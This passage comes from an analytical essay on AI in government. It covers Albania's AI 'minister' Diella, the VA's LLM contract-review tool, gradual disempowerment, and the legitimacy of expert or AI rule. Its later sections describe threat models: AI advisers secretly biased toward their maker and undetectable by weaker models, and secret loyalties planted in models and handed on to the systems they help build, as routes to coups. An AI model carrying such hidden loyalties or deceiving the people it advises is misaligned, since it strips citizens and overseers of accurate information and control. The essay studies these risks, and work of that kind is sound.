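So far, though, Diella seems to have done very little as a minister. It had not yet begun its role in tenders in August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that the system made decisions on its own. According to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, the software would probably at least partly decide which bids win, but the details were not public. The government says that auditors will be able to check the whole process and that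 officials will always make the final decision. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that it was too early to assess Diella properly.

The opposition Democratic Party has made two criticisms of Diella. Gazment Bardhi, who leads its members of parliament, calls the minister "pure propaganda", while his colleague Jorida Tabaku warns that AI could become a black box that centralises power. If Diella is only propaganda, it decides nothing and can't centralise much power. Both criticisms could still be right if Bardhi's applies to Diella now and Tabaku's would apply once the government gave Diella the role it has described.

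### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine Democratic members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry. The court sent the case to a full hearing in November 2025, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), and rejected it on 8 October 2026.

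The court published its reasons a month later. As 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains, the judges did not rule on the substance of the complaint. They held that the decrees addressed one person, Rama, and laid down no general rules, so the court could not review them in the way the members wanted. They also held that the members could not bring a dispute about the powers of state institutions unless they showed harm to one of their own powers.

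The judges called Diella a platform without legal personality, and neither a minister nor a member of the cabinet. They wrote that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds a power by law remains responsible for how they use AI to exercise it. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges also set conditions for AI in public administration, including a clear legal basis, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if somebody may have manipulated its data.

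Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the court to decide the main question, and they argued that a minister must be a human who bears political and legal responsibility. They considered presenting software as a minister to be more than a matter of image.

The opposition had asked the government whether the police would arrest the programmer if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud. Under the majority's reasoning, responsibility would lie with the official who had the legal power to decide. But that official may have had little control over the decision. Suppose Diella ranks bids using a scoring rule that AKSHI wrote, and a procurement officer approves the top one. The officer is then responsible for AKSHI's choice, and she may be unable to explain it if the system is as opaque as the philosopher John Danaher fears such systems will be.

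Replacing a human minister also removes someone who could say no to the prime minister. A minister who thinks a tender is corrupt can refuse to sign, resign or talk to journalists. Diella can't do any of this on its own initiative, and according to Anliker, the agency behind it reports directly to Rama.

### The case against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025, prosecutors from SPAK, Albania's special office against corruption and organised crime, put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. They accuse both women of violating the equal treatment of bidders and of taking part in a structured criminal group. Prosecutors suspect they favoured certain companies by setting unlawful tender criteria, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. A court has ordered the seizure of more than €40 million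 in assets linked to the alleged scheme.

In August 2025, men seized Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur whose company had filed complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect the group that profited from the tenders of organising the kidnapping.

These accusations have not led to convictions, and press accounts conflict about how far the case has got. Koha wrote a month after the house arrests that prosecutors had not formally charged the two officials, whereas Anliker refers to an indictment. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that they faced charges but that nobody had been indicted. Translation and differences in timing may explain some of the conflict. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported that in October Karçanaj,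 by then the former director, was still under investigation and had to report to the prosecutors.

The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone rigged Diella. The case is relevant because it concerns the people who would have controlled the system, and because software does not prevent the kind of corruption the prosecutors describe.

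A tender with invented numbers shows why. Two companies bid to resurface a road, and the system scores each bid from 0 to 100 on price and quality. If w is the weight on price, the total is:

w × price score + (1 − w) × quality score

| | Price score | Quality score | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 90 | 60 | 75 | 78 |
| Company Y | 70 | 85 | 77.5 | 76 |

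Company Y wins if price and quality count equally, but Company X wins if price counts for 60 per cent. Both weightings look reasonable. An official who wanted X to win, and could guess roughly what each company would offer, would only have to set the price weight at 60 per cent before the bidding opened. The software would then pick X every time, and an auditor who checked its arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

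The software could still help against corruption. If the government published the weights well in advance and used the same ones for every road, an official would find it much harder to choose weights that favour a particular company. Software could also spot suspicious patterns across thousands of bids, such as companies taking turns to win. But these benefits depend on rules that bind the operator, and 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of the network's investigation, notes that there are still no clear details of how the algorithm will process and assess information.

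The same investigation found that moving services online had not always removed the middleman. About 95 per cent of Albania's public services are now available only online, and some older people pay private shops to use the website for them. One pensioner paid about $12 for a printout of a family certificate that the state provides free.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In the United States, a cruder AI tool with no title fed into decisions about real contracts. In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts to check. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, assigned a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, to help.

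ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, obtained Lavingia's code and interviewed him. He had no experience of government or health care. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of the tool on his second day, with AI writing some of the code. The tool gave an older OpenAI model the beginning of each contract, with instructions to extract details such as the contract's value and then assess whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts as munchable.

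Many of the model's answers were badly wrong. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were available in public databases. It processed only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. It flagged internet services for VA offices because they were several steps removed from patient care. ProPublica found that the model also flagged a contract from which it had failed to extract any details. That contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

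Some of these errors came from a weak model, and a current one could read every contract in full and get its value right. It would still need instructions that specify what to look for. Lavingia told the model to spare "direct patient care" but did not explain which support services hospitals need to provide it. He also listed work that VA staff could supposedly take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts on those grounds. But the VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and Trump officials were aiming to cut about 80,000 of its jobs.

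ProPublica also found that the only instructions meant to correct earlier mistakes were for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought that one set of these instructions probably came from a DOGE colleague who had complained that the tool wasn't "aggressive enough". Nobody seems to have added a correction after the model flagged something the hospitals needed. By choosing which of the model's errors to fix, the people writing the instructions made cancellation more likely.

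The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before the agency cancelled or reduced any. He also said the VA would not end contracts for services to veterans, or for work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia, too, said that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. He admitted that the code had flaws and said he would never recommend that anyone simply run it and follow its output.

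It's hard to tell how much the tool influenced the final decisions. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of them were on the tool's list. They included maintenance for a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. But two dozen is not many. If the VA had picked 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 of them would have been among the 2,000 that the tool flagged:

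2,000 × (600 ÷ 76,000) ≈ 16

The true overlap could be much larger, because the VA did not publish a reliable list for reporters to check. The available figures don't show whether the tool hardly affected the cuts or guided most of them.

The quality of the human review is just as uncertain. Before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, which is barely enough to explain what a gene sequencer does. Nobody has shown that the same limits applied to the tool's list, but they illustrate how little a human review can involve.

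### Comparing the two cases

A system's title is a poor guide to its power, and the three tests of delegation are more useful. Diella had the title of minister, but no one has shown that it influenced a tender. The VA tool put contracts at risk of cancellation even though it had no official standing.

| Test | Diella | VA contract tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Rama promised tenders free of corruption; the government has not explained how the system will assess bids | Trump ordered the review; Lavingia and DOGE colleagues defined what to cut |
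| Who can see what is done? | The government promises audits but has not explained the method | Outsiders can read a version of the instructions but can't see who cancelled each contract |
| Who can withdraw the authority? | Rama, or a parliament in which his party has a majority | The VA's leaders or the president; Congress could pass a law |

Both goals had some democratic basis. Rama's party won the 2025 election on a promise to join the European Union by 2030, which requires Albania to tackle corruption, and American voters had elected the president who ordered the review. But neither country's legislature turned the goal into rules for the software. In the American case, an engineer wrote them on his second day in the job, and he had to decide what counted as essential to a hospital.

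The VA tool was easier for outsiders to inspect, largely because Lavingia posted a version of the code online in late March, with Musk's approval. Contractors read it to find out why they might lose their contracts, and experts could go through his instructions line by line and point to undefined terms. This is a real advantage of AI over human discretion, since nobody can examine an official's private reasons that way. But the VA itself had not disclosed that AI helped to choose the contracts, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he spoke to a magazine about his work.

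Reading the code also doesn't show who acted on the results. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't tell who made the final decisions. Sania and colleagues describe this as a danger of fragmented systems, which spread responsibility among so many people that it is hard to hold any of them to account. Lavingia could say he had only delivered a list, and reviewers could say DOGE had sent it. Albania's arrangement is more centralised, so voters at least know to blame Rama, but Sania and colleagues warn that systems run by the executive often escape formal oversight.

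Diella's authority should be easy to withdraw for now, since officials still run the tenders and would only have to carry on without it. The difficulty is political, because Rama's majority makes parliament unlikely to force him to drop the system, and the court has ruled that opposition members can't challenge the decrees in the way they tried. The judges' requirement that institutions be able to suspend an AI system helps, but the institution with that power over Diella would probably be AKSHI or the prime minister's office.

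Withdrawing the VA tool would do less good, because switching it off would not restore cancelled contracts. The VA declined to say whether it would keep using the tool. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the agency had disclosed. It also reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King complained that the list the VA gave them in May 2025 was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". Without an accurate list, Congress could not tell which services veterans had lost or which contracts to restore.

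## Why power once handed over may be hard to take back

Congress had the legal power to restore the veterans' contracts but had no accurate list of those contracts. Better records would have solved that problem, but they would not help against people who have taken over decisions and refuse to give them back. A legal right to withdraw authority works only if those people would lose something by refusing.

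### What rulers need from the people they rule

Rulers usually lose something by refusing to give power back, because they depend on their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because of this dependence, and that AI could end it.

| What rulers need | How people can withhold it | What AI might put in its place |
|---|---|---|
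| Work | Strikes | AI systems and robots |
| Taxes on wages and spending | Refusing to pay | Taxes on AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | Refusing orders | Autonomous weapons |
| Everyday compliance | Protests, and officials who drag their feet | Surveillance, and software that carries out orders |

People seldom have to use these powers, since a ruler who expects a general strike will usually avoid provoking one. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that labour is especially valuable as leverage because nobody can confiscate it. A government can lock workers up, but then it loses their work. (Forced labour shows that this is a little too strong, although it takes a lot of guards.)

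### Why elites conceded the vote

In 1831, the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced a bill to give more people the vote, but told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was. He said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", and that he wanted to make a revolution unnecessary.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) offers a theory of why a rich elite would give the vote to poor people who would use it to tax them. The poor can threaten a revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The elite could promise to keep paying them to stay calm, which seems cheaper than giving them the vote. But the poor don't believe the promise, because they know the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. The vote solves this problem by letting the poor set the taxes themselves in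 later years.

An example with invented numbers shows when payments are enough. Average income in a country is £300 a year, but a typical worker earns £100. A 30 per cent tax on everyone, shared out equally, would give her £160: £70 of her own pay and a £90 payment. A revolution would destroy so much that she would end up with £120 a year. Let q be the share of years in which a revolt is possible. If the elite pays only in those years, her average income is

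100 + 60q

The promise is worth more than the £120 from a revolution only if q is more than a third. If revolts are possible one year in ten, the promise is worth £106, and the elite has to concede the vote. If they are possible every other year, it is worth £130, and the elite can keep power by paying in the years when a revolt is possible. (The original model also gives less weight to income in the distant future.)

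A frequent threat of revolution makes democracy less likely, because it makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but no real democracy until 1919. People whose leverage is temporary have more reason to turn it into lasting rights.

The British evidence fits fairly well. Riots preceded the 1832 Reform Act, which still left the great majority without a vote. Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 came just before the 1867 Reform Act, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all made democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

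Elites may also have extended the vote because they came to believe in political equality, because rival factions were competing for new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women. The more these explanations matter, the less democracy depends on the threat of revolt, and the less it would suffer if AI removed that threat.

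Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that an elite can't take the vote back once it has granted it. Their theory therefore explains how people gained power but does little to explain how they might lose it. They relax this assumption in later work, and in *Theory of Political Transitions* they point to many Latin American coups whose purpose was to reduce redistribution.

### What changes if AI does the work

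In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho applies the theory to AI. He argues that elites supported public education, health care and democracy partly because they needed skilled workers and feared unrest. If AI and robots can do the work, strikes will no longer halt production. AI could also help a government find and suppress dissent, or keep people too entertained to protest. Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

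The earlier example shows that automation could affect people's leverage in two opposite ways. If AI halved the worker's wage to £50 while average income stayed at £300, the same tax would then give her £125.

| Situation | Her income with no concessions | After a revolt | With the vote | What the elite must concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt possible one year in ten | £100 | £120 | £160 | The vote |
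| Revolt possible every other year | £100 | £120 | £160 | Payments in those years |
| AI halves wages; revolt possible one year in ten | £50 | £120 | £125 | The vote |
| AI halves wages and also defends the elite | £50 | Less than £50 | £125 | Nothing |

Lower wages alone make revolt more attractive to workers and make workers harder to buy off. Workers lose their leverage only when a revolt would fail. If AI replaces office workers long before it replaces soldiers, governments will therefore face many angry people who can still resist. But people will lose the means to resist before they have much reason to if AI replaces soldiers first.

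Taxes could shift power too. Carvalho expects mass unemployment to cut income tax revenue just as more people need benefits, so the government would have to "strike a deal" with AI companies for the money. In return, the companies would gain a say in how the government spends it. This assumes the companies could threaten to leave. Data centres are slow to build and impossible to move, which gives the country that hosts them some power over their owners. Other countries would have less power, because a company can charge its local branches for using its technology and record the profits in a tax haven.

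### Oil states as the nearest evidence

No country has yet run mainly on AI, but several governments get most of their revenue from oil. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, because their rulers collect income from a resource and need little from their citizens. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar estimates that oil provides about 90 per cent of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the country as its private wealth. In the Gulf states, where citizens have little representation and migrant workers have few rights, the figure is around 70 per cent. In Norway, a healthy democracy, it is about 30 per cent.

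Norway might have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, in which case today's democracies could hope to survive AI in the same way. Or it might have stayed democratic because oil never paid for most of the state. That explanation is much less comforting, since Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. Norway had both advantages, so we can't tell from its example which one mattered.

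Larger studies disagree about whether oil harms democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Some oil states may have been undemocratic before they found oil.

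AI also differs from oil in ways that weaken the comparison. Oil states still need people to fight, teach, build and run hospitals, even if many of those people are foreigners. Advanced AI might replace all these workers, which would leave citizens weaker than they are in the Gulf. On the other hand, governments often own their oil, while private companies own most advanced AI. A state that relied on AI revenue might depend less on its citizens and more on a handful of companies, so its rulers would have their own reasons to resist that shift.

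### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in work, government and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen without a coup, a rebellious AI or anyone wanting it. Each company or agency would only have to keep choosing the cheaper or better option.

They distinguish between two ways in which people influence society. Some are explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Others come simply from being needed. A company that needs staff has to offer bearable conditions even if no law requires them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence in three areas:

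- In the economy, people who lose their wages also lose much of their power as customers, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
- In culture, people have always written the stories, spread the ideas and kept each other company. As AI does more of this, ideas can spread without being good for the people who hold them.
- In the state, AI can raise the revenue, do the paperwork and provide the security. Laws may also become too complicated for people to follow without AI's help.

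The losses could reinforce each other. Suppose AI companies pay half of a country's taxes. The government relaxes its rules on AI to protect that income, and the companies replace more workers with AI. They spend some of the profits on lobbying and on AI companions, and people who are fond of their companions vote against restricting them. The next government then finds it even harder to tighten the rules.

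People often use one part of society to repair another. When factory owners would not shorten the working day, voters got governments to do it. When governments lie, journalists can expose them. If people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, they have no part left with which to repair the others, so Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible. People might still vote, but their votes would change less and less.

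The individual steps are plausible, but the claim that they add up to a permanent loss is a prediction with little direct evidence. Retired and unemployed people are a counterexample, since they contribute little to measured economic output but can still vote, and in many countries pensioners are a powerful group. When her interviewer raised this, Hadshar replied that most of the world's people don't live in democracies and that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly. She also did not want to rely on the goodwill of whoever ended up in charge. The example may also not apply to an economy that needs almost nobody's work. Pensioners now have allies whose work is needed, because nearly everyone hopes to grow old and most pensioners have working children, but in such an economy those allies would be no stronger than the pensioners.

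### Hadshar's three dynamics

Hadshar's own account for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, pays more attention to people who deliberately seek power. She expects three dynamics to work together. The first is power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of an institution. The second is economic forces that make some companies or countries rich enough to influence or ignore institutions. The third is epistemic interference, her term for damage to the public's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. This damage can be deliberate, as in a propaganda campaign, or result from secrecy and rapid change.

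Wealth, political control and public confusion reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, control of a government brings wealth, and a confused public is slow to resist either. Hadshar considers damage to public understanding the least studied of the three, and the evidence for it so far is mixed. AI can be very persuasive in a single conversation, but in an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden argument barely changed people's views.

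She illustrates the danger with an invented company, Apex AI. Citizens consent to some of what happens, though less meaningfully as time goes on.

| Year | What happens | Where citizens consent |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex's AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council. Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. | Voters elected the government that creates the council, but they can't see the terms. |
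| 2032 | AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, which would control 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models predict economic collapse, and the president's plan dies. | Most people want to beat China, and their own AI advisers tell them that the merger will help. |
| 2035 | The economy has tripled. The two companies' systems draft most proposals, assess them and control what other council members learn. | Hardly anyone objects, because hardly anyone can find out what is going on. |

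The consent given in 2029 is much like an ordinary delegation. An elected government gives a body authority in an emergency, and a later government could abolish that body. Secrecy already makes this a poor delegation, but the country could still take the power back and bear the consequences. By 2032, closing the council would endanger most of the government's income, and the advisers predicting disaster would be working for the company that benefits. People support the merger on the basis of false information, as a patient might agree to surgery after a dishonest diagnosis.

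By 2035, the executives could take over openly, but they don't need to. The council is like the imaginary legislature, whose members keep adopting the top-ranked draft, except that someone has arranged the ranking to benefit themselves. No one ever asks the public to give up democracy.

The scenario depends heavily on the council's AI systems being secretly biased towards Apex by 2032, in a way that weaker models can't detect. If an auditor discovered this, the public might well turn against the merger. Without the secret bias, Apex would still hold its council seats and pay taxes the government needs, but it would have to win its arguments more honestly. Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised, and it is more useful as a list of things to watch for than as a forecast.

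She does not expect anyone to abolish the vote in a country like the United States. In the future she described to 80,000 Hours, party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Almost nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous payments. People are getting richer and are happy enough to vote for these candidates. Meanwhile, a few people decide foreign policy and investment, which hardly come up in the campaign.

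Hadshar's account overlaps a great deal with the idea of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose power even if it ends up with AI systems rather than a small group of humans. Hadshar considers only human groups, mainly to keep the problem manageable, and does not think the distinction is very important. The distinction may also matter little to voters who can no longer change anything.

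### Coups that need no consent

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe a more direct danger. A coup normally needs soldiers who will follow illegal orders and officials who will go along with the result, and any of them can refuse. Military AI trained to obey one person would not refuse, so a small group might seize power without persuading anyone.

80,000 Hours describes several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state might have military systems trained to be loyal to them personally rather than to the law. The head of an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty, which those models then pass on to the systems they help build. Or a group with much better hacking skills might take over a country's military AI. A coup would not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they convinced everyone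 else that they had already won.

Such a coup needs no consent from the public, but earlier consent could make it easier, because an elected government would probably have bought the AI systems legally and with public support. Critics reasonably point out that armies adopt new technology slowly, but Hadshar worries that a military with little practice at checking AI might suddenly adopt a lot of it when a rival does. Coups are almost unknown in mature democracies, so it is hard to judge from past experience how likely this kind is.

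Examining an AI model for secret loyalties could help prevent a coup, but it would do little for people who are losing influence because nobody needs their work.

### Would competition spread the power?

If many companies offered good, cheap AI, no single one could threaten to cut off a country or a critic. This seemed more possible after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that suggested advanced AI might cost much less than people had thought. Carvalho takes the possibility seriously but argues that profits could move to the companies that build products on top of the models, much as Google, Facebook and Amazon earned more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment. Governments might also restrict powerful models for security reasons, which would protect the companies still allowed to sell them from competition.

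His more important reply is that the loss of leverage does not depend on the number of AI companies. If 40 of them compete to sell cheap artificial labour, wages may fall even faster. Competition would still make it harder for companies to keep a secret agreement with a government, and a journalist whom one company refused to serve could go to another.

A related objection is that no company will pull far enough ahead to dominate. Some of Hadshar's scenarios do depend on such a lead, including one in which a single company outgrows the rest of the world economy. If a company with 1 per cent of world output doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would produce half of the world's output after about seven years and 99 per cent after about fourteen. If it grew by 20 per cent a year, reaching half would take about thirty years, leaving much more time for competitors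 to catch up and governments to intervene.

Some evidence from 2026 supports the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other in that field. But a president who buys loyal military systems from several competing companies doesn't need any of them to have a runaway lead, and neither does a group of executives who all want weaker oversight. Hadshar says slower progress would make her less worried about secret robot armies but would leave the other dangers in place. She would be much less concerned if AI stopped improving altogether.

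### Would people notice in time?

Citizens will have AI too, and it could read budgets, contracts and voting records for them. Hadshar agrees that this could make the public much better informed. She worries about the gap between ordinary people and the most powerful organisations, which will have more data, more computing power and models that they don't release. These organisations could also buy AI analysis much faster than anyone can hire people to do it.

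The gap between a citizen's AI and a company's best model may matter less for warnings than for other tasks. Even a weaker model can detect that the same firm keeps winning contracts if it has the records. Keeping those records secret would hinder a good model almost as much as a poor one. A biased adviser is more dangerous than a weak one, because its users may never learn what it left out.

Many people would be suspicious of a chatbot's opinion of its own maker. Hadshar replies that people once distrusted the internet too, and that change may become too fast to follow without AI. She worries more about journalists and judges, whom everyone else relies on to expose abuses, than about the average voter.

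### Would the law hold?

Hadshar gives several reasons why a small group might take control of everything even though almost nobody wants that, including most people who are powerful now. Billionaires, generals and rival companies would all lose out, so they have reason to defend the existing rules. But events might move faster than courts and legislatures, which already struggle with the speed of AI. A war, mass unemployment or another urgent problem could distract people. The winners might become rich enough to buy off anyone who could stop them. She also points out that people often fail to act on risks they share.

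The 2026 elections give some reason for optimism. Americans noticed what AI companies were doing, rejected data centres and made national AI laws more likely. But voters did this while the economy still depended on their work, so the elections don't show what would happen if it no longer did.

Governments could also share the wealth, and Hadshar expects them to try. A generous payment would keep people comfortable, but the government could later cut it, and people without jobs couldn't strike in response. Acemoglu and Robinson make the same point about payments from a nineteenth-century elite. Redistribution between countries looks even less certain, because rich countries give poor ones very little today, and people in poor countries can't vote in the countries where the AI companies pay tax.

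Before any of this happens, people who work with their hands could become more valuable for a while if AI learns office work long before robots can lay pipes or care for the elderly. They could use that time to demand stronger rights, as British workers did when their threats were still effective.

Even if citizens failed to take power back, the loss might not last forever. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and the Soviet Union was visibly losing to its rivals before it collapsed. A single world power would have no such rivals, and AI could carry out a dead ruler's wishes indefinitely. Hadshar is still sceptical of claims that any regime would be permanent, but thinks even ten years of such rule would be worth preventing.

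### The falling share of income that goes to workers

If AI were already making workers less necessary, one of the first signs might be a fall in their share of national income. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* tracks the share that employees receive as pay and benefits. That share fell from 58 per cent in 1980 to 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), while the share going to corporate profits rose from 6 per cent to nearly 12 per cent.

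A separate official measure of workers' compensation as a share of the value of output fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947.

Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the record low in workers' share of output. Scheid (2026) attributes it at least partly to companies' growing use of AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind it largely came before the AI boom. GDN Online also attributes the decline to weaker trade unions and globalisation, which have reduced the share for decades. By Scheid's figures, the share fell by 1.2 percentage points in a year, much faster than its average decline since the 1980s. This is consistent with a new cause, but one year is too short to establish a trend.

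Some of the decline in workers' share of income also has nothing to do with company owners. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* explains that national income includes the rent homeowners would earn if they let out their own homes. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent and rental income by 92 per cent. When house prices push up this estimated rent, workers' share falls even if no employer has replaced any workers.

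The figure is even weaker evidence about political power. In England and Wales, income inequality was close to its peak in 1871, four years after the Reform Act gave many working men the vote. Those workers were poor but still had leverage, because factories could not run without them. The cause could also run the other way. Acemoglu and Robinson cite research by the economist Dani Rodrik showing that workers tend to receive a larger share in democracies, so a falling share may partly reflect influence that workers have already lost through weaker unions. Better measures of whether Americans are losing this leverage would be how much of the government's revenue still comes from wages and how much of the economy would stop if workers went on strike.

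## Whether rule by experts or AI can be legitimate

Losing control over decisions can wrong citizens even if whoever gains it decides better and means well, because governing well doesn't give someone the right to govern. Similarly, a burglar has no right to take your money even if he would spend it more wisely than you. Philosophers call a government legitimate if it has the right to make rules and force people to follow them. Dahl doubted that wiser, well-meaning guardians exist. But even if a country found some, human or artificial, whose policies would leave nearly everyone better off, their rule could still be illegitimate. Critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with the philosophical work on it, according to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024).

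### Knowing better and having authority

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, breaks the argument for epistocracy into three claims:

1. Political questions often have true and false answers.
2. A few people know the true answers significantly better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power.

Estlund argues against rule by experts by denying that knowing more about politics gives anyone the right to rule. Many democrats instead reply that politics is only a matter of preference, or that nobody's judgement is better than anyone else's. Estlund thinks these replies are weak, because anyone who believes that sex discrimination is unjust already accepts some moral truth, and almost everyone can think of people whose political judgement is dreadful.

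In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should be in charge because they know best what to do. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but the surgeon's right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Most people have never consented to their government either, so something else must justify its power. Estlund requires a justification that every "qualified" point of view can accept. Objections from people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule others, don't count. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the Pope knows God's will, an atheist can properly reject a law whose only justification is Catholic doctrine. In the same way, people can reasonably doubt the experts' expertise, so it can't justify rule by experts even when the experts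 are right.

A lot depends on which views qualify, and Estlund deliberately leaves the list unfinished. If an AI had set excellent policies for fifty years, doubting its skill might become as unreasonable as doubting an astronomer who predicts eclipses. The requirement may also be too strict. Mulligan argues in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that it would rule out democracy along with every other plausible system.

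Estlund gives a partial answer in a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote. He grants that majorities rule over minorities in a democracy, but says that epistocracy adds an "invidious comparison", a claim that some citizens are better judges than others. Giving citizens equal votes doesn't depend on that claim. His answer won't satisfy people who think most voters are incompetent, because they don't regard equal votes as a neutral starting point.

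### Extra votes for the educated

John Stuart Mill proposed a mild epistocracy in which everyone has at least one vote and educated people have more. In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund considers this version the hardest to reject, because he grants that a better-educated population would govern more wisely, which seems to imply that giving more votes to its best-educated members would help too.

Estlund replies that these people may have other traits that cancel the benefit. University graduates may be richer or whiter than the population, for example, and judge badly as a result. A government could correct this by giving extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matches the public in class, race and sex. But the sample might still contain a higher share of bigots than the public, or have some other flaw nobody has tested for. American literacy tests once kept many poor black Southerners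 from voting, so this suspicion isn't unreasonable. By his standard, it counts as an objection if a qualified person could hold it, even if it is wrong.

*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to an AI, which has no class or race. The suspicion of hidden flaws probably still applies, though, because people choose an AI's data and instructions, and testers look mainly for the faults they can imagine. A taxpayer may reasonably suspect that a company's model favours the company, even if the suspicion is wrong.

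Good decisions still matter. If only fairness mattered, a country could replace elections with a coin toss, which gives everyone the same influence and costs much less. Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance, in a way that people holding any qualified view can recognise. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner whom he privately thinks innocent, because a proper trial binds people even when its verdict is mistaken. Trials would not have this authority if juries chose verdicts at random.

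### Brennan's right to competent government

Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016), uses the jury example to argue against Estlund. Suppose the jurors in a murder trial ignore the evidence and convict the defendant because they dislike his face. Even if he is guilty, he has a right to object, because they used force against him without judging the case properly. Voters also impose their decisions by force, on people who can't easily leave. If a majority elects a government without knowing what that government plans to do, Brennan thinks the majority wrongs everyone who has to live with the result.

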